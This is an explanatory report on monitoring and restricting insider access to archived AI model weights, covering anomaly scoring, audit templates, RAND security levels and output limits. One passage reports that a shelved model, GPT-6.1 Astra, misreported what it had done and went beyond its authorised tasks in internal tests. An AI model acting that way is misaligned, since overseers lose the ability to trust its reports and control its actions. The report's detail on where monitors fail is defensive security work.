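# Insider threat monitoring for access to frozen model weights

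## What frozen model weights are and who can misuse them

An insider is anyone who could use their authorised access to harm an organisation. Insider threat monitoring means watching how insiders use their access to valuable assets, so that the organisation can detect theft, sabotage or other misuse. At a company that develops AI models, the files that hold the models' weights are among the most valuable assets an insider can reach.

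Developers keep many frozen weight files long after training ends. A small group of staff can copy, run, alter or delete them, and written policy often leaves open what those staff may do. Here, a custodian is anyone whose job gives them standing power over the stored weights, their encryption keys or their access logs. People disagree about the remedy. Some would monitor how custodians behave, some would restrict access so tightly that there is little to monitor, and others would judge custodians only by rules announced in advance. The disagreement depends partly on practical facts about the files and who can reach them.

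### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The second *International AI Safety Report* describes them as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers of closed models, whose weights stay private, seldom publish their parameter counts, so outsiders can only estimate file sizes. A model with one trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or one terabyte at one byte per parameter. Files of that size fit on a single commercial hard disk, but they are far larger than the documents and code that most employees move in a day, which makes a transfer conspicuous in network traffic records.

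Training a model costs far more than running it. Sella Nevo, director of the Meselson Center at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, compared the two costs in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting talent and infrastructure. Running a large language model, by contrast, usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Someone who takes the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Nevo granted that this person may still need to know the model's exact architecture and must have some machine learning skill, but he called these "small potatoes" compared with the cost of training.

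A copy also frees its holder from most of the developer's safeguards. Some of these, including software that monitors customers' requests and filters that block dangerous questions or answers, run outside the model on the developer's machines, so they have no effect on a copy running elsewhere. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, places many content and use restrictions in this second group. A holder can remove trained refusals with further training, as Bengio and colleagues describe for models whose developers publish the weights. Once copies have spread, the developer can neither recall nor repair them.

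A stolen copy may lose value as newer models appear. When Rodriguez raised this, Nevo answered that it depends on what the thief wants. In a race between countries or companies, an old model is worth less, though stealing one could still save years of work. If the fear is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, the arrival of a better model a few months later doesn't reduce that danger.

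That answer holds for a dangerous model that nobody else can get, but it is weaker for much of what an archive contains. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best public-weight models on prominent benchmarks. A closed model that is two or three years old is therefore likely to have a rough equivalent that anyone can download. Stealing the closed model would then add little to the general danger, although its design may still be a trade secret and its loss would still hurt researchers. An archive can hold such a model next to one that is stronger than anything on the market, and the two need different levels of vigilance.

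### Retired, held-back and archived models

Frozen weights, as the term is used here, are the stored parameters of a model whose training has ended and which the developer has retired, held back from release or archived. (Machine-learning engineers also call a layer "frozen" when they hold it fixed during fine-tuning, which is a different matter.)

Retired models are the most visible kind of frozen weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promise that the company, which develops the Claude models, will keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use from then on, for at least the company's lifetime. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid ruling out options irreversibly and to be able to bring past models back, and it called the promise a small and low-cost first step. A company that has promised to keep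 all these weights cannot reduce the number it has to guard by deleting old ones. The archive also grows quickly. By December 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* listed 20 retired model versions, eight of them retired that year.

A retired model may still be in use. On Anthropic's public list, "retired" means that the model is no longer available and requests to it fail. But according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept that model available to paying users of its chat service, and to programmers on request, after retiring it on 5 January 2026. Amazon's Bedrock service and Google Cloud's managed version of Claude also have their own retirement dates, so a model can be retired on one platform and still in use on another. Before a monitor flags a read of a retired model as unusual, someone has to check whether any service still loads it.

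Models held back from release are fewer and usually more sensitive. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cited a New York Times report in also saying that the model was shelved because it failed to meet safety standards.

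In a comparable case, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2 in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the company had no plans to ship it, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described it as more capable than Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Developers can use such models internally or unfreeze the weights for further training. While the weights are in storage, their custodian controls a model with no public equivalent and, in Astra's case, one that its own developer judged unfit for users.

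Archived checkpoints get the least public attention. Engineers save a model's state at intervals during training so that they can resume after a hardware failure, and researchers keep some of these checkpoints to study how the model developed. A checkpoint can be larger than the finished model because it may include the training algorithm's working values as well as the weights. It may also date from before the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, in which case a thief would not need to undo that training.

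Anthropic's preservation promise mentions released models and models in significant internal use, but not checkpoints. A custodian who deletes an old checkpoint to free disk space therefore breaks no public commitment. If internal policy doesn't address such deletions either, no written rule permits or forbids them, which leaves a policy gap.

### What freezing changes for a monitor

While a model is in training, thousands of processors constantly read and update its weights, so changes are normal and an improper read is hard to pick out among the many proper ones. After training ends, people open the files much less often. A researcher might compare an old model with a new one, a safety team might investigate a past incident, or an administrator might move the archive to new storage. Each access should have a purpose and a requester that a reviewer can check, and there are few enough for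 a small security team to review them all.

A monitor judges each new access against a baseline, the record of normal behaviour. People seldom open an archive of frozen weights, so behaviour analytics, software that scores each user's departures from a baseline, has less data here than in a busy office system.

Freezing the weights makes alteration much easier to detect, because the developer can check them with a cryptographic hash. This function turns a file of any length into a short string, 64 characters in the common SHA-256 version. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. The developer computes the hash when the weights go into storage and again at intervals. A mismatch means the file has changed, which needs an explanation because frozen weights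 should stay the same. The check would be useless during training, when the weights are supposed to change.

A changed hash may have an innocent explanation. Converting the weights to a new file format or compressing them changes the hash, as does re-encrypting the archive if the hash covers the encrypted version. Checking the hash also means reading the whole file, so a monitor has to count scheduled checks separately from reads by people. The reference hashes only help if the developer stores them where people who can alter the weights cannot alter the hashes.

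A hash cannot reveal that someone copied the weights, because copying leaves the original file unchanged. The evidence is in the log of who opened the file, the use of the decryption keys, and the volume of data that left the storage system. To detect copying, the misuse with the gravest consequences, the monitor therefore depends entirely on records that other custodians maintain.

### Custodians and the misuses open to them

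Five kinds of misuse matter for frozen weights. Copying is the hardest to reverse. Unapproved running means loading a stored model for a purpose nobody approved, possibly without the filters used when it was in service, and it can happen without any file leaving the building. Alteration is dangerous because somebody may later restore the model and trust it. Deletion can destroy research material or evidence that an inquiry needs, and can break a promise to preserve the weights. Finally, a custodian can give someone else access by granting a permission or handing over a key, and a reviewer who checks only who read the weights will miss the custodian's role.

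Job titles vary between companies, but the powers tend to divide along these lines:

| Custodian | Ordinary work | Misuses most open to this person |
|---|---|---|
| Storage administrator | Maintains disks and backups, moves files to new systems | Copying, alteration, deletion |
| Key holder | Controls the keys that decrypt the weights | Letting someone else in; deletion in effect, since losing the only key makes the files useless |
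| Researcher with restore rights | Loads an old model for an approved study | Unapproved running, copying |
| Log administrator | Maintains the record of who opened what | Altering or deleting the record, which can shield any of the five misuses |
| Cloud staff | Run the data centres and machines where the weights sit | Copying, deletion, letting someone else in |

A storage administrator who lacks the keys cannot use the encrypted files they copy without help, and a key holder with no access to storage has nothing to decrypt. Separating these powers is a form of access control that changes what a monitor should look for, because serious misuse would then require two people to act together.

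Cloud providers' staff are insiders if their jobs give them authorised access to the machines, though they are easy to overlook because another company employs them. Amazon and Google operate some of the platforms that serve Claude, which implies that the weights are on systems that Anthropic's staff do not run. Anthropic could monitor those systems only as far as its contracts allow.

RAND's work on weight security, as Nevo described it to Rodriguez and Harris, sorts attackers into five categories by capacity and puts insiders in the third, with large cybercrime groups. An insider may have less skill and money than such a group but starts with far more access. Many of the same defences work against both.

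Nevo also used a calculation to show how the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access. If 50 employees can read the weights and the chief executive is 98% confident in each of them, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore nearly two-thirds. With 20 employees, the chance of at least one leak is about one in three.

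This calculation works better as an argument for short access lists than as an estimate of risk. The 98% expresses how well an executive can know an employee, not a measured rate of theft. The calculation sets no time period, and it treats employees as independent, though a shared grievance or a strong office culture would affect many of them at once. If two in every hundred people with access leaked weights, the public record would probably show more leaks.

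### The public record on weight theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Press coverage through early December 2026 does not appear to report one either.

People with legitimate access to weights have leaked them, and Nevo recounted two cases. Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023, when the company was giving the weights to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish them anyway. In 2024, someone anonymously posted Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Mistral's chief executive blamed an "overenthusiastic employee" of a client and joked about attribution. Neither leak was the kind that worried Nevo, because neither company was guarding the files closely. They are still relevant to insider monitoring because each apparently required only one authorised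 person choosing to upload a file.

In the clearest insider case of 2026, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to a Reuters story published by CNA, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The charge remains an allegation, and the FBI was still investigating.

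In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security at OpenAI and Anthropic was at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not independently verify this. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reported that Anthropic had acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders, but maintained that no leading developer had reached the required level.

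The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a victim may never notice, and a company that does notice has commercial reasons to say little. Nevo estimated that intruders in the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which began in 2019, had about 14 months of undetected access to government departments and large companies. The record does suggest that theft in which the stolen weights turn up in public is rare, but how often a custodian has quietly run or copied a stored model is unknown.

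### An invented archive

Any calculation about monitoring needs to include how many people can access the stored models and how often they do so, but developers do not usually publish these numbers. This report therefore uses a hypothetical archive with 20 custodians and 40 legitimate reads a year. A read means that one person opens the weights of one model for an approved purpose. Scheduled hash checks and automatic loading by servers do not count.

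The archive is read about once every nine days, an average of two reads per custodian per year. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each read, the reviews take 20 hours a year. Judging what is normal for one person is harder, because a custodian who opens the archive four times in a year has doubled the average with only two extra reads.

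## The case for watching how custodians behave

Somebody has to be able to open a stored model. Anthropic's promise to preserve its released models, for example, commits its staff to moving the files to new disks as old ones fail and restoring a model when a researcher has a good reason to study it. A developer can reduce the number of people who do this work, but the weights would be unusable if nobody did it.

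Supporters of behavioural monitoring argue that permissions control who may open a file but not what they do next. For example, two researchers with the same permissions could restore the same retired model, one for an approved study and the other to show a friend. Both would pass the access check, so distinguishing them requires looking at whether a study exists, what they ran and where the data went. A two-person rule, under which nobody can complete a sensitive action alone, makes misuse harder, but two people can agree to misuse the weights together, and someone still has to administer the system that enforces the rule.

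Monitoring behavior can also catch an outsider who has stolen a custodian's password. Access controls treat the outsider as the custodian, but the outsider may still work at odd hours, open models the real custodian has never needed, or send data to an unfamiliar machine.

Hospitals similarly tend to let staff see far more patient records than their work requires, log the access and look for misuse afterwards. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) describes why they allow such broad access. Residents and medical students change departments as often as once a week, so nobody can keep detailed permissions up to date, and denying access at the wrong moment can harm a patient.

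The comparison with hospitals supports behavioural monitoring less than it first appears to. Delaying a restore by a day harms no patients, and an archive has far fewer users than a hospital, so a developer could restrict access much more tightly before the work suffered. The argument for monitoring is strongest for the few people who would still have access then.

Timing matters more for weights than for medical records. A two-terabyte file transfers in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, and in less than half an hour at ten. A weekly log review would find the copy too late for the developer to recall it. To prevent the loss, a monitor has to check volume and destination during the transfer, and someone on duty needs the authority to stop it. Deletion and alteration leave more time to respond if a clean backup exists.

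### From a log entry to a human reviewer

Monitoring begins with the access log. Fabbri and LeFevre studied the log at the University of Michigan's hospitals, whose main fields were the time, the user, the patient and a code for the action. A log for stored weights needs the same basic facts, with a model in place of the patient.

Each log entry has to be traceable to one person. *Rev5 Control Guidance*, from the US government's cloud security programme, FedRAMP, reproduces controls from a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One of them, AU-10, calls for irrefutable evidence that a particular individual, or a process acting for them, performed an action. If four storage administrators share one account, the log does not meet this requirement, because a reviewer cannot tell which of them opened the file. Access controls also have to protect the log from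 the people whose actions it records.

From each entry the monitor extracts features, the measurable properties that it will compare with normal behaviour. Five are useful for weights.

| Feature | What the monitor records | An innocent reason for an unusual value |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Hour and day of the read | An urgent incident, or work from another time zone |
| Volume | Amount of data read or sent | A move to new storage |
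| Destination | Machine or network that received the data | A newly installed evaluation cluster |
| Model | Which weights, and how sensitive they are | The first study of an old checkpoint |
| Approval ticket | A request naming the person, the model and the purpose | Spoken approval during an outage |

The monitor then compares the features with a baseline and calculates a score. One simple method estimates, for each feature, the probability p that an ordinary read would look at least this unusual, and adds up the surprises:

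score = −log₁₀(p₁) − log₁₀(p₂) − log₁₀(p₃) …

Suppose that 5% of ordinary reads happen at least as late in the evening as this one, half involve at least as much data, and 1% go to a destination at least as rare. The three terms are 1.3, 0.3 and 2.0, for a total of 3.6. Adding them is valid only if the features are independent, and they often are not. For example, a storage migration runs at night, moves a lot of data and sends it to a new machine, so the method counts the same cause three times.

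Next, an analyst triages the alerts. They close those with a known cause, such as a scheduled hash check or a service that still loads a retired model, and rank the rest by score and by how much harm the access could do. A late-evening read of a model the developer held back as unsafe deserves attention before a more unusual read of a model with a free equivalent. Finally, a reviewer, who should not be one of the custodians, asks the person who read the weights and their project lead what the read was for.

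In a busy office system, only events with high enough scores reach a human reviewer. In the hypothetical archive, a reviewer can examine every read, so the score only sets the order and urgency of review. But the same custodians also use email, code repositories and ordinary servers, and nobody can review all of that activity by hand.

### The person's own past and the peer group

Everything after the log depends on what the monitor treats as normal. The most obvious standard is the person's own history. A common formula is

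z = (x − m) / s

where x is the number of reads this week, m is the person's average weekly number and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the weekly numbers vary. Analysts often treat a z above 3 as unusual.

This formula fails for rare events. A custodian who reads the archive twice a year averages 0.038 reads a week. If the reads come at random, the standard deviation is the square root of that average, about 0.2. A week with a single read then has a z-score of 4.9, so every legitimate read would set off an alarm. A better method is to calculate the probability of at least one read in a week directly. Here it is 3.8%, so such a week should occur about twice a year.

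A short history is also a poor guide to a custodian's habits. If custodians all average two reads a year, chance alone leaves about 14% with no reads in a given year and about 5% with five or more. In an archive with 20 such custodians, nearly three would appear never to need the weights and one would appear to use them heavily, even though all 20 have the same need.

A monitor can draw on more data by comparing each person with colleagues in the same role. The formula is the same, but m and s now come from the peer group. This comparison can reveal someone whose use has been unusual from the start, which would look normal against their own history.

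Small groups distort this comparison too. If the group's average includes the person under review, z cannot exceed (n − 1)/√n in a group of n people. The limit for four storage administrators is 1.5, so a threshold of 3 would never flag anyone. A group needs at least 11 members before a score of 3 is possible. Leaving the person out of the average removes the limit, but if none of the three remaining colleagues has opened the archive, their standard deviation is zero and z is undefined.

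Job titles are an unreliable way to form the groups. At Michigan, Fabbri and LeFevre instead linked employees who opened the same patients' records, giving more weight to records that few people had opened. If k people opened a record, each pair among them gained a link of 1/k², so a pair gained 1/4 if only they had opened it and 1/100 if ten people had. A clustering program then divided the network into groups. One clearly consisted of cancer centre staff, and another combined psychiatric staff with the medical students on rotation there that week. The same method could group a researcher with a storage administrator because they worked on the same restored model, but 40 reads a year would produce very few links.

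### The task as a baseline

The third standard ignores how often people open files and looks for a work reason. In its simplest form it gives a yes or no:

explained = 1 if a work record connects this person to these weights at this time, and 0 otherwise

Fabbri and LeFevre developed this idea for hospitals under the name explanation-based auditing. They reasoned that the reason for a legitimate look at a patient's record usually leaves traces elsewhere in the hospital's database. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her file. The general form of such an explanation is called an explanation template. It has to form a chain from the patient to the employee who opened the record, so Alice's appointment with another doctor would not explain Dr Dave's access.

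The researchers tested the method on one week of real records, with identities removed. The log held about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 employees to the files of 124,000 patients. They matched it with some 51,000 appointments, 3,000 visits and 76,000 documents, and later added laboratory, medication and radiology orders.

Basic templates explained 90% of the accesses. They covered appointments, visits and documents that involved the employee, as well as repeat accesses to files the employee had opened before. Repeats made up most of the log. The appointment, visit and document templates explained only 11% of the accesses in which an employee opened a given file for the first time, though 75% of those accesses concerned patients with a recorded event. The database usually named the doctor but omitted the nurses and others who worked with that doctor.

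The groups filled much of this gap. Fabbri and LeFevre built them from the first six days and tested them on the seventh. They added a template under which an employee's access counted as explained if a close colleague had an appointment with the patient. Together with the basic templates, it explained over 94% of all accesses that day. They also wrote a program that found useful templates automatically. Its shortest templates explained 34% of first accesses on the seventh day, and longer ones that used the groups explained 73%.

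A template that explained every access would be useless, so the researchers mixed in an equal number of fake accesses, each pairing a random employee with a random patient. They then measured what share of the explained accesses were real. The share stayed above 90% with broad groups and data on appointments, visits and documents. It fell to 66% when the researchers added laboratory, medication and radiology orders, because more records also create more accidental connections.

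The 94% figure shows how well records account for ordinary work, but the study did not measure how many real cases of misuse the method would find. After one improper look at a file, every later look counts as an explained repeat, so a monitor for weights should require a current reason for each read. The fake accesses were also random, whereas real snoopers choose a patient for a reason and often have some connection to that patient.

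Later work has not fully closed this gap. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), a paper on health records that several providers share, credits early studies like this one with showing that logs could help detect misuse. It also finds that these studies had too little context, focused on single providers and lacked validated measures of success. The focus on single providers matters for AI developers too, because the ticket for a read may be in the developer's system while the log is in a cloud company's.

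Even so, the task baseline suits frozen weights better than the other two. It needs no long history, so it works for someone on their first day. It also flags individual accesses, whereas many behaviour monitors flag users. Fabbri and LeFevre argued that flagging accesses is better when staff generally behave well and misuse records only in isolated cases, which plausibly describes custodians.

An archive would also have far fewer unexplained accesses to investigate. If 6% of Michigan's accesses lacked an explanation throughout the week, the hospital would have had about 270,000 to investigate. The same share of the invented archive's 40 reads is two or three a year. An archive could do better still by requiring a ticket before each read. Hospitals avoid this because it burdens staff who open records all day, but it would add little work for a custodian who reads the weights twice a year.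 The ticket is reliable only if someone other than the requester confirms that the study or storage move exists.

### Three reads in one week

The danger of relying on frequency alone becomes clear when a custodian in the invented archive makes three reads in one week. The usual starting point for counting rare events is the Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly k events is

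P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

A custodian who makes two reads a year has a weekly λ of 2/52, or 0.038. The probability of three or more reads in a week is 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2), or about 9 in a million. Twenty custodians over 52 weeks make 1,040 custodian-weeks a year, so the expected number of such weeks is just under 0.01 a year, or roughly one a century across the whole archive.

This result depends heavily on assumptions whose errors all bias it in the same direction, yet an investigator could easily present it as strong evidence of wrongdoing.

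The first problem is that the calculation counts reads in weeks that start on Monday, but three reads in seven days would matter to an investigator regardless of which day the period starts. If we count any seven-day period, the model predicts one such cluster about every 35 years.

Custodians also don't share the work equally. Suppose three researchers make 12 reads a year each, and the other 17 custodians make four between them. The archive still has 40 reads a year and an average of two per person. Even if every read is independent, about once every four years one of the three will now have a calendar week with three or more reads.

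The largest error is assuming that reads are independent, when in practice they come in bursts. A team that wants to compare a new model with six old ones will restore all six within a few days because it needs them together. If the archive supports two such projects a year, and one researcher makes all six reads for each, it will have two weeks a year with at least three reads. That is about 200 times as many such weeks as the Poisson model predicts, all from legitimate work.

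The century figure therefore shows only that the reads did not arrive independently at a steady rate, and nobody who knew the work would have expected them to. It also isn't the probability that the custodian is innocent, which depends on how common misuse is.

A better monitor would count projects rather than individual reads. Six reads under one approved ticket would count as one event, and a read of a seventh model that the ticket didn't mention would stand out. Frequency is still a useful prompt for review. A reviewer who sees three reads in a week should look for a project that connects them. The lack of such a project would be better evidence than the number of reads.

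### Standards, leave and rotation

Official standards already call for such monitoring, but they leave most of the details, including what counts as unusual, to the organisation. Control AC-2(12) in NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, has organisations monitor accounts for atypical use and report it to designated staff. A related control, AU-6, which FedRAMP reproduces, requires them to review audit records at set intervals for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity. A developer could satisfy the wording with a crude count of reads or with a careful check of whether each read had a work reason.

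RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives AI developers more specific advice. It sets out five levels of protection for the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems. Level 3, which should be likely to stop insiders and organised cybercriminals, includes behaviour analytics that build baselines for users, critical systems and the accounts that software uses. Sudden increases in data access, new routes to sensitive material and odd administrative actions would produce alerts for investigation. Level 3 also includes short-lived administrator rights that require a ticket or similar justification, so the task baseline would have records to draw on.

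Level 4 adds much more intrusive surveillance. A security team would combine records of building entry, travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings and the content of communications to look for departures from normal patterns. It would do this because an employee can pass on an idea in a conversation. The case for watching conversations and travel is weaker when the asset is a weight file, because nobody can convey a trillion parameters by talking, and most copying of weights has to pass through machines that the developer or its cloud provider can log.

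Level 4 also includes mandatory leave and duty rotation. An employee with powerful access has to take time off, or periodically swap duties, while someone else does the job. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say this is meant to reveal irregularities while the usual operator is away and to limit long periods of unsupervised access. The stand-in may find an unexplained copy on a backup disk, a scheduled task that runs a stored model for no known project, or a permission that nobody remembers granting.

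Having a second person take over during a custodian's holiday works best for detecting misuse that needs regular attention. It is less likely to reveal a single copy made months earlier. A log with no reads during the holiday is no evidence either way, because a custodian who reads the archive twice a year would average fewer than 0.1 reads in two weeks. The benefit comes from the handover, when the second person has to understand and account for everything the custodian maintained.

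Rotation has drawbacks. It resets each person's behavioural baseline, because new duties produce new behaviour, and it can give more people access. If each person can be trusted with 98% confidence, as Nevo assumes, raising the number of custodians from 20 to 25 to supply stand-ins would raise the chance of at least one leak from about 33% to 40%. A developer can avoid widening access by rotating duties among existing custodians and withdrawing their old rights at each change.

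The experts whom RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human spying were primary risks and that behavioural monitoring deserved investment. This is informed opinion about what should work, not a measurement of how much theft monitoring prevents. *AI Security Priorities*, which shares three authors with the RAND report, includes secure hardware for running models and tamper-resistant modules for weights in its ten most important areas for progress, but not staff monitoring. The two positions are compatible because the ranking concerns where the field most needs new work, and behaviour analytics is already an established commercial product.

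### Developers' insider-risk teams

Developers publish little about how they watch their own staff, and much of what is public concerns OpenAI. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for someone to lead its insider-risk work and linked the job to its commitments to the White House. The person hired would combine data from several sources, develop indicators of insider threats, use behaviour analytics, and investigate suspicious activity with the legal and personnel departments. The advertisement describes most of the pipeline set out above, but it is evidence only of what OpenAI intended and gives no results.

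In 2025 OpenAI cut part of the team responsible for keeping model weights and other proprietary details from reaching outsiders, according to Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. The Information first reported the story. OpenAI confirmed the changes and said it needed to adapt to a wider range of threats as it grew. That explanation fits either a reorganisation or a real reduction in monitoring, and Zafar does not say how many people left, which would help to decide between them.

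OpenAI was tightening access in the same year. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in July that the company had introduced fingerprint scans and was developing projects under a system called "tenting", in which only staff admitted to a project could see its information. Tighter access controls may reduce the number of people a monitoring team has to watch, but the team is still needed.

By early 2026 OpenAI was reportedly using its own models to find the sources of leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which also relays The Information, describes security staff giving the system a news article about internal matters. The system then searches internal documents, Slack messages and email for the published information and lists who had access to it. It is unclear whether this has identified anyone. Such a list might include hundreds of uninvolved people for a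 widely shared document, but roughly just the custodians for a stored model. Investigators would still need the access log to see which custodian opened the file.

The arrest of an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recorder in October 2026 renewed questions about the company's controls. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that a court filing alleges he also used an AI tool meant for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. His job evidently gave him access to the tool, so the allegation concerns what he looked for. A permission check would allow such searches, but a record of employees' behaviour could capture them.

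OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and governments, and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job". One person familiar with the matter said a senior executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August. Former employees were more critical. Some staff had warned for years that too many people could see too much information, and that anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects. Better monitoring would not have addressed that complaint, which was about how many people had access.

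## The case for restricting access instead of watching people

Supporters of strict access control argue that if no custodian can copy a stored model alone, the developer has little reason to study any custodian's habits. The controls apply equally to everyone, so nobody has to judge whether a colleague's evening work looks suspicious. They also restrict a thief using a custodian's password, or an AI agent that a custodian has set to work in the archive.

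Prevention is especially valuable against copying because the developer cannot recall a copy and because, as *AI Security Priorities* warns, one compromised insider could take years of research in minutes.

The argument for restricting access is stronger for frozen weights than for models in service. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) assumes that frontier models usually have to be available online, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. An old checkpoint has no customers, so its custodians can wait a day for permission to open it. Checking each of the invented archive's 40 reads in advance need not take a second person longer than reviewing them afterwards. However, if a retired model still serves customers, its servers need continuous access to at least one copy.

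Weights are also easier to lock up than most secrets. According to RAND's 2026 report on AI design knowledge, a developer can centralise and secure weights, while knowledge of techniques is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

Restricting access can also make a policy gap less dangerous. Suppose no rule covers whether a researcher may copy a checkpoint to a faster server. With open permissions, the researcher decides alone, and a reviewer may later find the copy suspicious. If copying requires a second person's approval, the two have to decide whether it is acceptable before the researcher makes the copy.

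### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts for the 2024 report, including 14 from frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. The report defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

At RAND's level 1, a developer encrypts the weights and logs which account opened them and when. Level 2 adds a log that nobody can edit, and the developer must either prevent stray copies or regularly search its network for them. It may keep weights only on servers, never on laptops. RAND did not design level 2 to stop insiders, although it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

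Level 3 of RAND's security levels is the first that should stop insiders and cybercrime gangs. At this level, even authorised users lose direct read access to the weights, because anyone who can read a file can easily copy it. At Level 4, critical protections move from software into hardware. Level 5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it.

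In *Security*, a talk about data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 or moving into level 3. Thiergart co-leads a cross-industry task force on level 5, but the estimate was personal. Thiergart also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which level 2 already forbids.

Level 3 also limits how many people hold each kind of access. RAND suggests at most 100 people who can run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 who can work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies. These limits would allow all 20 custodians of the invented archive to have copying rights. The limits suit a large research company, but an archive could manage with two or three people able to make copies. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of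 people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

The 2024 levels cover only theft and copying, not deletion or alteration. Central storage can make a deletion worse because it leaves fewer surviving copies. A developer that has promised to preserve old models needs a backup under the same controls, with a different person in charge of it.

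RAND described its 2024 benchmarks as a rough tool for comparison, not a standard. Its *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, is closer to a standard. It proposes 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, which a developer could introduce step by step within six to 12 months. The controls address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the SP 800-53 catalogue, which also covers accidents, natural disasters and privacy.

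The number of controls a developer has implemented is a poor measure of its protection against custodians. In 2024, RAND grouped insiders with cybercriminals because stopping either takes a similar investment, but acknowledged that the measures overlap only partly. A developer could therefore implement many of the 262 controls and still do little to protect the weights from its own staff.

### Central storage and hardened interfaces

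To reach level 3, a developer first finds every copy of the weights and moves each one to one of a few central stores on dedicated machines. Researchers can no longer make extra copies for convenience. The developer then puts a hardened interface between the stores and their users, which is software designed to let people use the weights without being able to copy them.

RAND offers three designs. In the simplest, the user sends text to the model and receives only its answer. The security team has to certify that nobody could reconstruct the weights from repeated use. In the second, the user can run any code inside a sealed environment, but only a small amount of data can leave it. In the third, the user works freely on a computer with no network connection, in a room where security staff keep out storage devices.

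Archive work needs more than one of these. The text interface is enough for a researcher who wants to put old test questions to a retired model, but not for one who wants to study the model's internal calculations. RAND notes that popular software for this kind of research gives the user full access to the weights, so that work would have to move to the isolated room or wait for new software.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, goes further. It proposes keeping the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated systems that each occupy a single building and run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights would run outside the enclave.

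### Limits on outbound data

An output limit uses the size of the weights as a defence. The calculation is simple:

time to remove a file = size of the file ÷ permitted rate

RAND's example is a server that releases 400 kilobytes an hour. (RAND converts this to about 100 bits a second, but it is about 111 bytes, or 890 bits.) At that rate, copying out a two-terabyte model would take about 570 years. Because a thief might settle for a compressed copy, RAND advises developers to assume four bits per weight. A model with one trillion parameters is then 500 gigabytes, and copying it out would still take about 143 years.

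The total across all users matters more than any individual's limit. RAND also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need 500 months to remove 500 gigabytes, but 50 acting together would need ten. Their quotas add up to 600 gigabytes a year, which is 30% of a two-terabyte model. Yet RAND's suggested ceiling for all output is 1% of the model's size per year, which would allow only one researcher the full quota.

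Some of RAND's experts considered output limits incredibly useful. Others said they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work. The harm should be smaller in an archive. At RAND's example rate, an archive could send out a thousand 500-word answers, about three megabytes of text, in under eight hours.

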